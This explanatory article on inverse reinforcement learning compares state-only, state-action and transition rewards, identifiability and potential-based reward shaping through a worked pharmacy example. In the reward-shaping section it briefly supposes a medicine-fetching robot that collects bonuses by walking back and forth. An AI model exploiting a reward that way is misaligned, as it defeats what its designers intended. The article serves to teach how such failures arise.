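# State-based and action-dependent reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

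## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent values from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything that can happen, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

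Suppose a person who needs medicine goes to a pharmacy and pays for it. They may value having the medicine and pay only because that is how to get it, or they may value paying itself, so that the same medicine would be worth less to them, or nothing, if they didn't pay. Both motives may be present at once, and for most people they presumably are. The purchase looks the same in every case, but the explanations predict different behavior if the pharmacist leaves the counter and the person could take the medicine without paying.

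The question matters to an observer who wants to predict what the person will do when conditions change, but not to one who only wants to imitate the person in the same pharmacy under the same conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the need for such predictions as the reason for wanting the actual reward rather than just one that reproduces the behaviour. They trace the point to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a summary of past decisions is a poor guide to future ones. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which have been among the world's highest for so long that there is little historical evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and used that to compute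 how they would behave under other taxes. They concluded that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would increase revenue and reduce emissions.

### States, actions and values

Both fields describe the agent's situation with a Markov decision process, which consists partly of *states* the agent can be in and *actions* it can take in them. The medicine buyer example needs only two states, "needs medicine" (N) and "has medicine" (M). In N, the person can pay for the medicine, take it without paying, or wait.

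*Transition probabilities*, P(s'|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. In the medicine example they are all zero or one. Paying and taking both lead to M, waiting leaves the person in N, and M is permanent, with nothing further to decide. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so any history that affects what happens next must be included in the description of the state.

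The reward can depend on the state, on the state and action, or on the whole transition from one state to the next. The definitions here need only r(s,a), the reward for doing a in s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. In the medicine example γ is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

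A *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent begins with action a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), with the sum running over the possible next states s'.

The *advantage* of an action is its Q minus the Q of the best action available in that state. It is zero for the best action and negative for the rest, and it measures how much an action gives up once its later consequences are in the account. (Many authors subtract V instead. The differences between actions come out the same.)

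Suppose, for illustration, that having the medicine gives a reward of 1 per step, paying gives −0.5, taking gives −3 because of guilt or fear, and waiting gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, V(M) is 10. Paying then has the value −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5, and taking has the value −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. Someone who waits can pay at the next step, so waiting has the value 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. Paying is the best action, and the advantages are 0 for paying, −2.5 for taking and −0.85 for waiting. Waiting is better than taking, even though it leaves the person without medicine for now, because it delays the medicine by only one step.

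### The inverse problem

All of that goes from a reward to behaviour. Control theorists asked how to go from behaviour back to a reward more than thirty years before machine learning researchers did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started with the rule a controller uses to steer a machine and asked for every cost function that makes the rule optimal. Kalman found a complete answer for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs. A stable rule is optimal for some cost of this kind if and only if a quantity computed from the feedback loop has magnitude at least one at every frequency. Some rules fail this test, so an observer can discover that a controller is not minimising any cost of this kind.

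Control theorists usually split the cost into one part for the system's state and another for how hard the controls work. In the pharmacy example, these are close to how much a person minds lacking the medicine and how much they mind what it takes to get it. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* that behaviour alone cannot determine the whole cost, because multiplying every part by the same positive number leaves the best controller unchanged. Most earlier work removed this ambiguity by assuming the control cost, which is convenient but means that only the state cost is inferred from behaviour. Cao, Li and colleagues instead treat the control cost as unknown. They show that when the other costs are known, behaviour determines the control cost uniquely if and only if no control signal is a fixed weighted sum of the others.

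Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. The observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what it senses, along with a model of its surroundings, and must find the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. The central difficulty was having to choose from a large set of such rewards, a condition they called degeneracy.

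Inverse reinforcement learning is extremely ill-posed, meaning that the data fall far short of singling out one reward function. If the agent receives the same reward c at every step, every policy earns c/(1 − γ) and is therefore optimal, so this constant reward "explains" any behaviour. A controller could fail Kalman's test, but no policy can fail when the choice of reward is this unrestricted.

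Forbidding constant rewards is not enough, as the medicine example shows. Suppose an observer sees the person pay every time. Here are the action values in N under three different rewards.

| Reward | Pay | Take | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step with medicine, −0.5 for paying, −3 for taking | 8.5 | 6 | 7.65 |
| 1 for paying, 0 for everything else | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 at every step, whatever happens | 10 | 10 | 10 |

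Paying is a best action in every row. The top row describes someone who wants the medicine and dislikes parting with the money. The middle row describes someone who enjoys paying and has no use for the medicine. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that any observed behaviour can be made optimal the way it is in the middle row, by rewarding whatever the agent was seen to do and giving nothing for anything else.

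Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out the constant reward, whose margin is zero. But they acknowledge that the margin is a heuristic. It reflects which explanations the analyst prefers, and the person's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

### Choosing well, but not always

Part of the problem is the assumption that the agent always takes the best action. Barring ties, such an agent takes only one action in each state, so an observer learns which action is best but not by how much. In the top row of the table, where the penalty for taking is 3, the person would still pay if it were 30 or 0.6, and would stop paying only if it fell below 0.5.

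In real records, people in the same observed state do different things. A model that allows only one action per state gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single observation of another action refutes it. Rawat and Rust call this statistical degeneracy.

Both fields therefore work with what may be called a *soft-optimal chooser*, an agent that picks better actions more often but not always. The probabilities follow the softmax formula:

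π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), with the sum running over all actions b available in s.

The scale λ controls how noisy the choice is. As λ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and as λ grows, its choice becomes closer to uniformly random. The Q in the formula must account for the agent's later choices being noisy too, so the value of a state is λ ln Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), which is higher than the Q of the best action whenever the state has more than one action.

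Divide the probability of one action by that of another, take logarithms, and the sum in the denominator drops out:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ ln [π(a|s)/π(b|s)].

This is why frequencies are much more informative than a single best action. They vary smoothly with the reward, and they show how much better one action is than another as well as which is better. An observer can therefore reject a reward even when it correctly predicts the most frequent action. For example, with the reward on the top row of the table and λ = 1, a soft-optimal chooser chooses to pay about 55% of the time, to take 5% and to wait 40%, so an observer who sees markedly different proportions can discard that reward. The problem is still ill-posed, because the probabilities of three actions in a state must sum to one and so supply only two independent numbers for three unknown rewards.

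The scale of the rewards is a convention, because doubling every reward and λ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, much as scaling all the costs by the same factor leaves Kalman's controller unchanged. Setting λ to 1 means measuring rewards in units of the noise in the person's choices.

Economists and machine learning researchers usually explain the noise in people's choices differently. Economists usually hold that the person does the best thing every time, but for reasons that include passing circumstances the observer cannot see. Perhaps the card reader was broken on the day they took the medicine. If these hidden shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, the result is exactly the softmax formula. Machine learning researchers usually get the formula by adding to the reward a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the policy spread over several actions.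 Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with the scales matched, the two accounts yield the same action values, policy and distribution of records, so they cannot be distinguished using any amount of data on states and actions. Rawat and Rust find the entropy account odd as psychology, since it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. They have a point, but the choice between the accounts does not affect what an observer can compute from the frequencies. It does affect how one interprets the rarer actions, which are not mistakes on the economists' account.

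### The medicine example with numbers

From here on, the example uses a discount of 0.9 and a softmax scale of 1, and the person in N pays 81% of the time, takes 9% of the time and waits 10% of the time. An observer can estimate each percentage by dividing the number of times the person chose that action in N by the number of times they were in N. Because M is permanent, each run leaves N once and never returns, so the counts have to come from many separate runs, such as one for each new prescription. Over 1,000 choices in N, the observer would expect about 810 payments, 90 thefts and 100 delays.

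From these frequencies, the action value of paying exceeds that of taking by ln(81/9), or about 2.20, and that of waiting by ln(81/10), or about 2.09, so the advantages are 0 for paying, −2.20 for taking and −2.09 for waiting. This person finds taking and waiting almost equally unappealing, whereas the invented reward in the earlier table made waiting far more attractive than taking.

The state descriptions deliberately leave out money. If they included the person's bank balance, paying would lead to "has medicine, poorer" and taking to "has medicine, no poorer", and a preference between the actions might be a preference between those two states. With money left out, paying and taking are *actions with the same effects*, because from N they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. The person still pays nine times as often as they take.

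## Rewards on states, on actions and on transitions

The person in the medicine example chooses to pay nine times as often as to take, although both actions lead from state N to state M. Whether a reward function can account for this difference depends on its inputs, and researchers use three forms of reward function.

A *state-only reward*, r(s), assigns a number to each state. A *state-action reward*, r(s,a), assigns one to each action in each state, and a *transition reward*, r(s,a,s'), assigns one to each combination of state, action and next state. With n states and k actions in every state, a state-only reward has n free values, a state-action reward has nk and a transition reward has n²k. For ten states and five actions, the counts are 10, 50 and 500. In the medicine example, M has only one action, carrying on, so the counts are 2, 4 and 8.

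The wider forms include the narrower ones. A state-action reward that is the same for every action in a given state is effectively a state-only reward. A state-only reward can value only the states the agent visits. Batra explains in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) that a state-action reward can distinguish between actions immediately, and a transition reward can favour or penalise a particular next state.

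In the medicine example, the state and action fully determine the next state, so knowing the next state adds nothing. To make it matter, suppose for now that taking fails one time in five because the pharmacist catches the person, who then stays in N. Here are all three forms, with invented numbers that keep the earlier −0.5 for paying and −3 for taking.

| What happens | r(s) | r(s,a) | r(s,a,s') |
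|---|---|---|---|
| In N, pays, ends in M | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| In N, takes, ends in M | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| In N, takes, is caught, ends in N | 0 | −3 | −7 |
| In N, waits, ends in N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In M, carries on, ends in M | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state-only column has the same entry for everything that starts in N. In the original example, where taking always succeeds, paying and taking therefore have the same action value, r(N) + γV(M), whatever the values of r(N) and r(M). This means no state-only reward on these two states can explain someone who pays nine times as often as they take. A state-action reward can, but only if r(N,pay) exceeds r(N,take) by about 2.20, which is also the gap between the two action values.

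### Being in a state and arriving in one

A state-only reward depends on the state the agent is in now. The reward can instead depend on the state the agent arrives in, written r(s'), which seems the purest way to describe someone who cares only about outcomes. The agent has to choose an action before the next state is determined, so its choice depends on the expected reward, Σ P(s'|s,a) r(s'), which is a function of both the state and the action.

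Suppose the person gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in M and 0 for every other step, and taking still fails one time in five. In N, the expected reward is then 1 for paying, 0.8 for taking and 0 for waiting. Taking has a lower expected reward than paying only because it sometimes fails, but an analyst who saw only these three numbers might conclude that the person dislikes taking. An outcome-only model, which scores the states reached and gives no weight to the actions that led there, can therefore be written as r(s,a), so the notation does not show whether the person cares about the action itself.

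The difference between being and arriving is otherwise small. A reward of γr(s') on arrival produces the same choices as a reward of r(s) for being there, because it gives the same amount for the same state one step earlier, with the discount already applied. The two totals differ only by the reward for the starting state, which no action can change. (This is a case of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best policy as it was.)

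A reward for *getting* the medicine, rather than for having it, would be 1 for going from N to M and 0 for staying in M. It depends on both the state before and the state after, so it must be defined on transitions, even though it ignores the action.

### From transition rewards to state-action rewards

An analyst can turn any transition reward into a state-action reward by averaging over the next states. With a transition reward, the action value is

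Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')].

Splitting the sum in two gives

Q(s,a) = r̄(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), where r̄(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s').

This is the equation for a state-action reward, with r̄ as the reward. For taking, r̄ is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−7) = −3, which is how the table's two columns are related. Every action value stays the same, so the best policy and the softmax probabilities do too. Cao and colleagues therefore remark in their paper on identifiability that transition rewards add no generality when the decision process is fixed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that the agent can influence what happens only through its action, so it needs only an expected reward for each state and action to decide.

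That holds for an agent who cares about the expected total. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) shows how it fails for an agent who cares about risk, using a shop that has room for two units of stock and trades for two periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each sale brings in 8, each unit left at the end is worth 1, and customers want zero, one or two units with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The reward for ordering two units with empty shelves is −8, 0 or 8, depending on how many the shop sells, and averages 0. Replacing the rewards for each state and action with their average leaves the best policy and its expected total of about 6.56 unchanged. But if the shopkeeper wants the best possible chance of finishing with at least 9, that chance is 31.25% with the real rewards, while a calculation with the averaged ones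 gives 18.75% and a different policy. The shopkeeper's goal depends on the variation in reward within each state and action, which averaging removes, as *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also points out.

### From state-action rewards to state-only rewards

Removing the action from the reward function requires a different method. Averaging over actions would erase the differences in reward that guide the choice between them, so the analyst expands the state space to record the action.

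Converting rewards on actions into rewards on states is a standard exercise, which aimacode publishes online for students of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, works out the algebra for transition rewards and notes that the same principle covers actions. Each original step becomes two. The agent first takes action a in state s and moves to an auxiliary state, such as "has just paid", where only one action is available. The environment then moves the agent to the next ordinary state with the original probabilities. The auxiliary state carries the reward r(s,a), and ordinary states carry none.

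Two half-steps must discount rewards as much as one original step, so the new discount factor is √γ. The reward also arrives one half-step late, so the analyst divides it by √γ to compensate.

For the medicine example, √0.9 is about 0.949. The construction adds four auxiliary states to the original N and M, one each for paying, taking, waiting and carrying on. The reward is −0.5/0.949, or about −0.53, for "has just paid" and about −3.16 for "has just taken". If taking always succeeds, the value of paying in N is 0.949 × (−0.53) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5 and the value of taking is 6, both the same as before. A soft-optimal chooser's choice probabilities are also unchanged, because it has only one option in each auxiliary state.

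The new reward is formally state-only, yet it distinguishes paying from taking because the two actions now lead to different states, "has just paid" and "has just taken". Whether a reward on states can express a preference between two actions therefore depends on how detailed the state descriptions are.

For a transition reward, the auxiliary state must also record the next state. This takes many more states than averaging but loses less information. Ma and Yu use a related construction, in which the new states are pairs of successive states, because it preserves the whole distribution of total reward for a fixed policy.

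### Planning and inference

The choice of form hardly matters for planning in a known environment if only the expected total reward counts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the choice "usually a formality" when the aim is to model a task. They add that the equivalence may break down when the aim is to model a source of data, as it is in inverse reinforcement learning.

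A planner writes the description of the states and can add "has just paid", but an observer is limited to the existing records. Suppose a clinic records each week whether a patient has their medicine, but not how they got it. The observer can't add auxiliary states for paying and taking, because they can't tell from the records which patients belong in which state. If they then fit a reward on "has medicine" and "needs medicine", they are assuming that the patient's real reward is the same however the medicine was obtained. This is a claim about the patient, although it looks like a choice of notation, and Skalse and colleagues point out that it may or may not be warranted.

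If the notes do include payments, the observer can build the auxiliary states. But the reward then again has a separate value for every action in every state, so requiring it to be state-only no longer restricts it.

Restricting the form of the reward reduces ambiguity because it leaves fewer unknowns. Skalse and colleagues show that exact action values completely determine a state-only or state-action reward, but not a transition reward. However, this extra certainty is only as justified as the assumption that the reward has the restricted form. Cao and colleagues note that Ng and Russell assumed a state-only reward in their 2000 paper, so the assumption dates back to the field's first algorithms.

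A wrong restriction may not produce an error message. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) explicitly assume realizability, which means that the set of rewards the learner considers must contain at least one for which the observed behaviour is optimal. If it doesn't, their method still returns the reward under which the behaviour comes closest to optimal. The original medicine example illustrates the problem with someone who pays 81% of the time, steals 9% of the time and waits 10% of the time. Fitting a state-only reward to this behaviour by maximum likelihood gives about 2.5 per step for having the medicine, if lacking it counts as 0. This reward predicts that the person will pay 45% of the time and steal 45% of the time, even though it seems a sensible description of someone who needs medicine.

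Averaging over next states has its own cost for an observer, because the average depends on the transition probabilities. Return to the version where taking fails one time in five, and suppose the pharmacy installs a camera that raises the chance of being caught to 60%. With −2 for getting away and −7 for being caught, the expected reward for taking falls from −3 to −5. But other transition rewards also average −3 before the camera:

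| Reward for getting away | Reward for being caught | Average, 20% caught | Average, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −7 | −3 | −5 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | −11 | −3 | −7 |

All three people behave identically until the camera goes up. *Redistribution over next states* means moving reward between possible next states like this without changing the average. A planner who has the transition reward can recompute the average for the new pharmacy, but an observer who has learned only the old average of −3 cannot.

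So the remark that transition rewards add no generality depends heavily on the word "fixed". Batra approaches the point from the opposite direction, asking how much someone could learn about an unknown environment from the best actions for every possible reward of a given form. With transition rewards, they could work out the exact transition probabilities of every action in any state that offers a choice. With state-action rewards, some different environments have the same best actions for every reward, and with state-only rewards even more do. The proof for transition rewards uses a reward that averages zero in one environment and not in the other. In the pharmacy, this could be a reward of 2 for being caught, −0.5 for getting away and 0 for everything else. Taking is then worth the same as any other action at a 20% risk of being caught, but is strictly the best action at 60%.

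An observer who chooses a wider form can still misread the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that when the description omits relevant states, the learned reward can also reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. A driver who avoids a bridge because they think it is closed may appear to dislike the bridge. Likewise, the −0.5 for paying may mostly reflect the money that the medicine example leaves out.

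### Fitting concerns into the forms

Someone who takes the lift because they dislike climbing stairs would reach the same floor either way. If the state is only the floor, the reward must depend on the action, as in r(s,a), to represent this dislike. If the state also includes how tired the person is, r(s) may be enough, but only if they dislike being tired rather than the climbing itself.

A reward function that penalizes lying itself must depend on both the state and the action, as r(s,a) does. Saying "the bridge is open" is a lie if the speaker believes the bridge is closed but honest if the speaker believes it is open, so a fixed penalty on saying it would be wrong. A reward on the resulting state is enough for people who mind only that the listener ends up with a false belief. For someone who also objects to lies that nobody believes, the reward must depend on the action too.

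The enjoyment of a walk can be modelled as a reward on states or on actions, depending on how finely the model divides time. If "walk home" and "take the bus home" are single actions that end at the front door, the reward is on the action. If the model has a state for each stretch of the park, most of the enjoyment can be modelled as a reward for being in the park, but then sitting on a bench there would earn it too. If the person likes the walking itself, the model still needs r(s,a).

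A transition reward can depend on both an action and its outcome, which matters when a risky act happens to end well. Suppose someone drives home drunk and arrives safely. A person who minds only the harm would assign this trip no penalty, while one who minds the recklessness would penalize it as much as a trip that ended in a crash. A third person might penalize the safe trip a little and the crash far more. Only a transition reward can represent this third view. If the risk of a crash is fixed, people's choices may not reveal which view they hold. For example, if one trip in 100 ends in a crash, a penalty of 1 for every drunken trip has the same average as a penalty of 100 for each crash.

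None of the three forms of reward can depend on whether a person keeps a promise unless the present state records the promise. Whether returning a book today keeps a promise depends on what the person said last week, but even a reward on transitions depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. The Markov assumption does not guarantee that the state records the promise, because the promise may have no effect on where the book ends up.

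*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward on states, actions or transitions. In one example, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward of any of the three forms makes the four constant-direction policies better than all others. The reason is easier to see in a smaller example with two states and the same two actions in each, where the task is to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and if both are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in both states. The policies that choose the same action in both states are then also optimal, although the task forbids them.

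Such cases also arose when Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes this as a limit on rewards that are Markov with respect to the *same* state space. Adding the agent's last direction to the state solves the grid problem, because whether the agent keeps the same direction then depends only on the state and the action. Adding "has promised to return the book" to the state solves the promise problem in the same way.

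The addition increases the number of states only modestly if the analyst knows which part of the past matters. Recording the last direction multiplies the number of grid states by about four. Recording the last ten moves, in case some other feature of the past matters, would multiply it by more than a million.

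## How reward shaping blurs the three forms

Reward shaping, a technique for training artificial agents, shows how rewards of different forms can produce exactly the same behaviour. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, traces this idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described guiding animals through simple actions towards complex ones. The extra rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If a robot sent to fetch medicine earns a bonus for every step towards the pharmacy and loses nothing for stepping away, it may collect the most reward by walking back and forth.

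Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a kind of extra reward that cannot backfire in this way. (According to the lecture notes, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.) The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each transition:

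r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is called potential shaping. The rewards r' and r provably have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities are. The previous section moved a reward from being in a state to arriving in one, which is the special case where Φ(s) = r(s).

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Shaping adds this to its discounted total:

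[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same cancellation happens between each later pair of neighboring brackets. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's total by the same amount and does not affect which policies are best.

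The same sum can start from any state, so shaping lowers V(s) and every Q(s,a) in that state by Φ(s). The advantages do not change, because they are differences between these values. According to the lecture notes, shaping also doesn't change how far a policy falls short of the best one.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to lift a stone against gravity depends only on where the stone starts and ends. Likewise, shaping adds the same total to any two paths with the same start, end and number of steps. The robot that walks one step towards the pharmacy and one step back therefore gets the same total from shaping as if it had stood still for two steps.

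### One preference in three forms

Suppose a person cares only about having the medicine. Their reward is 0 in N and 1 in M, however they got there. This is a different person from the one who pays nine times as often as they take. If paying and taking always work, V(M) is again 10, and V(N) is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Here is the same reward under three potentials.

| Potential | Pay in N | Take in N | Wait in N | Carry on in M |
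|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 in N, 10 in M | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 in N, 10 in M | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |

The top row is the original state-only reward for having the medicine, and the middle row is a transition reward for getting it. The bottom row uses the value function as the potential. Paying or taking then gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, waiting gives 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and carrying on in M gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. This shaped reward has the state-action form and looks like a penalty on waiting, although the original rewarded having the medicine.

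Read literally, the rows describe a person who likes having medicine, one who likes obtaining it, and one who doesn't value it but dislikes waiting. All three get the medicine immediately, and each would lose 0.9 by waiting a step. Using half the value function as a potential gives a mixture, with a reward of 0.5 per step for having the medicine and −0.45 for waiting. An observer who fits a state-action reward and finds −0.9 for waiting therefore has no grounds for concluding that the person is impatient.

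The equivalence depends on the process continuing. If it stopped after one step, the person with the original reward would earn 0 from N whatever they did, while the person with the penalty would still have a reason not to wait. After one step, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the proof has not shrunk to near zero, and it depends on where the agent ends up. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the potential to be zero in states where a run ends.

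### The advantage as a reward

The bottom row of the table also lists advantages. When the potential is the value function, the shaped reward is r(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s). Its average over next states is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the advantage of action a in state s. For an agent that always chooses the best action, V(s) is the Q-value of that action, so the advantage is the difference between the Q-value of a and that of the best action.

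Since shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, the new value function is V − V = 0 everywhere. An agent with this reward can choose the action with the highest immediate reward without planning, because every state it might reach has the same value. The original agent had to look ahead to see that waiting delays the medicine, but the shaped reward already includes the loss from that delay.

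Learning algorithms can produce such rewards without anyone intending it. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) analyse a method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's state-action pairs from a learner's, and trains the learner to fool the classifier. The classifier combines the learner's action probabilities with a function f(s,a), which serves as the inferred reward. At the optimum, f(s,a) is the logarithm of the expert's probability of choosing a in s. For a soft-optimal expert with a noise scale of 1, this equals Q(s,a) − V(s).

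Fu and colleagues accept the advantage as a valid reward but call it heavily "entangled", because each action's score assumes that the agent will then follow the best policy for the training environment. In the medicine example, the −0.9 for waiting is correct only because the person can get the medicine at the next step, so such a reward may fail in a different pharmacy.

### What "only" means

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which later authors often summarise too broadly by calling potential shaping the only class of added rewards that preserves the best policy. For a particular reward in a particular environment, other added rewards can preserve it too. In the bottom row of the table, for example, changing the penalty for waiting from 0.9 to 5 leaves paying and taking as the best actions, although no potential produces this change.

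Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes are possible when the environment is fixed. A new reward has the same best actions as the old one if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

Σ P(s'|s,a) [r'(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action,

with equality for the actions that were best before and for no others. Ψ is the value function under the new reward. With a penalty of 5 for waiting, Ψ = 0 in both states meets the condition, and so it would with a penalty of 50.

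The converse concerns reward changes that preserve the best policy in every environment. Starting from the original reward for having medicine, subtracting 4.1 for waiting is the same change as raising the penalty from 0.9 to 5. Suppose the pharmacy starts posting medicine to anyone who waits, and it always arrives by the next step, while the counter is out of stock half the time. Under the original reward, waiting is best, with a value of 9 against 8.55 for trying the counter once and then waiting. With the extra penalty, waiting is worth only 4.9, while trying the counter until it has stock is worth about 8.2. The penalty therefore changes the best policy, which adding a potential to the transition reward could not do.

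The proof in the 1999 paper assumes that the analyst knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Analysts usually know more. A robot's designer may not know where a building's walls are, but does know that the robot can't jump from one end of the building to the other. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds with such partial knowledge. They require only that, whenever a state has two possible next states, what the analyst knows must allow one action to lead to one of them and a different action to lead to the other. They also specify that the added term must be safe for every reward it might be added to, and in every environment consistent with what the analyst knows. The extra charge for waiting isn't safe for every reward, even in the original pharmacy, because it would change the behaviour of someone who had a good reason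 to wait.

### Where the blurring stops

The columns for paying and taking match in every row of the table, and no choice of potential could make them differ. On average, shaping adds this to the reward for action a in state s:

γ Σ P(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The action affects the expected shaping term only through the transition probabilities. If P(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,b) for every s', shaping adds the same amount to the expected rewards of actions a and b, so the difference between them stays the same. Shaping therefore can't create or remove a preference between paying and taking. Under every potential, the gap is 2.5 for a person who gets −0.5 for paying and −3 for taking, and 0 for the person who cares only about having medicine.

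Jenner and colleagues provide a more general test. They compare pairs of two-step paths, called diamonds, that start in the same state and end in the same state. Shaping adds the same total to both paths, so it cannot change the difference between their discounted rewards. One diamond pairs paying then carrying on with taking then carrying on, and the difference is the gap in reward between paying and taking. Another pairs waiting then paying with paying then carrying on. For the person who cares only about having medicine, that difference is −0.9, the reward lost by waiting one step.

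In the medicine example, shaping leaves only these two differences fixed. The example has four rewards, one for each action in N and one for M, and the analyst can choose two potentials freely. If two reward functions agree on both differences, some choice of potentials turns one into the other. Jenner and colleagues prove the general version for environments where any two transitions out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later.

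They also give a rule for picking one standard reward from each set of rewards that shaping can turn into one another, which helps when comparing learned rewards. With equal weights on all transitions, the standard reward is the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. For the person who wants only to have medicine, this reward is about 0.02 for paying or taking, −0.50 for waiting and 0.45 per step in M. The convention is useful, but it describes the person no better than the rows of the table do, and here it hides the fact that the original reward depended only on the state.

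Shaping can change the rewards for paying and taking by different amounts if their effects differ. In the earlier version where taking fails one time in five, with the potentials still 9 in N and 10 in M, shaping adds 0 to the reward when taking succeeds and −0.9 when the taker is caught. The average addition for taking is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.18, while the addition for paying is still 0. As with the reward on arrival in the previous section, the risk of failure looks like a slight dislike of stealing.

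In principle, a potential can cancel a reward gap between two actions even if their effects differ only slightly. If taking failed one time in a hundred, a potential could cancel a real gap of 2.5 between paying and taking, but the potentials of N and M would have to differ by about 278. That would shift the gap between paying and waiting by about 250. An observer who knows roughly how much people mind waiting could dismiss such a reward as implausible, even though it would be consistent with the person's behaviour.

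Researchers have also studied potentials that depend on both the state and the action, which Jenner and colleagues derive as an extension of their framework. These potentials are still subject to the limit. The shaping terms still cancel when summed, except for −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. An agent that maximises the new total may therefore choose a different first action, so the change no longer preserves behaviour by itself.

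### How much shaping each form allows

An observer who assumes a narrower form of reward also rules out any potential that would take the shaped reward out of that form. A transition reward keeps its form under every potential. Skalse and colleagues point out that a state-action reward also does so in a deterministic environment, where the state and action determine the next state. That is why the penalty on waiting could be written as r(s,a).

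If outcomes are uncertain, the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) can take different values after the same action, as it does for getting away and being caught, but r(s,a) has only one value for both. For most potentials, adding the term to a state-action reward therefore makes the reward depend on the next state too. The analyst can instead add the term's average over next states, which was −0.18 for taking. The lecture notes confirm that the theorem also holds for this version. But the average depends on the transition probabilities, so the guarantee covers only the environment they came from.

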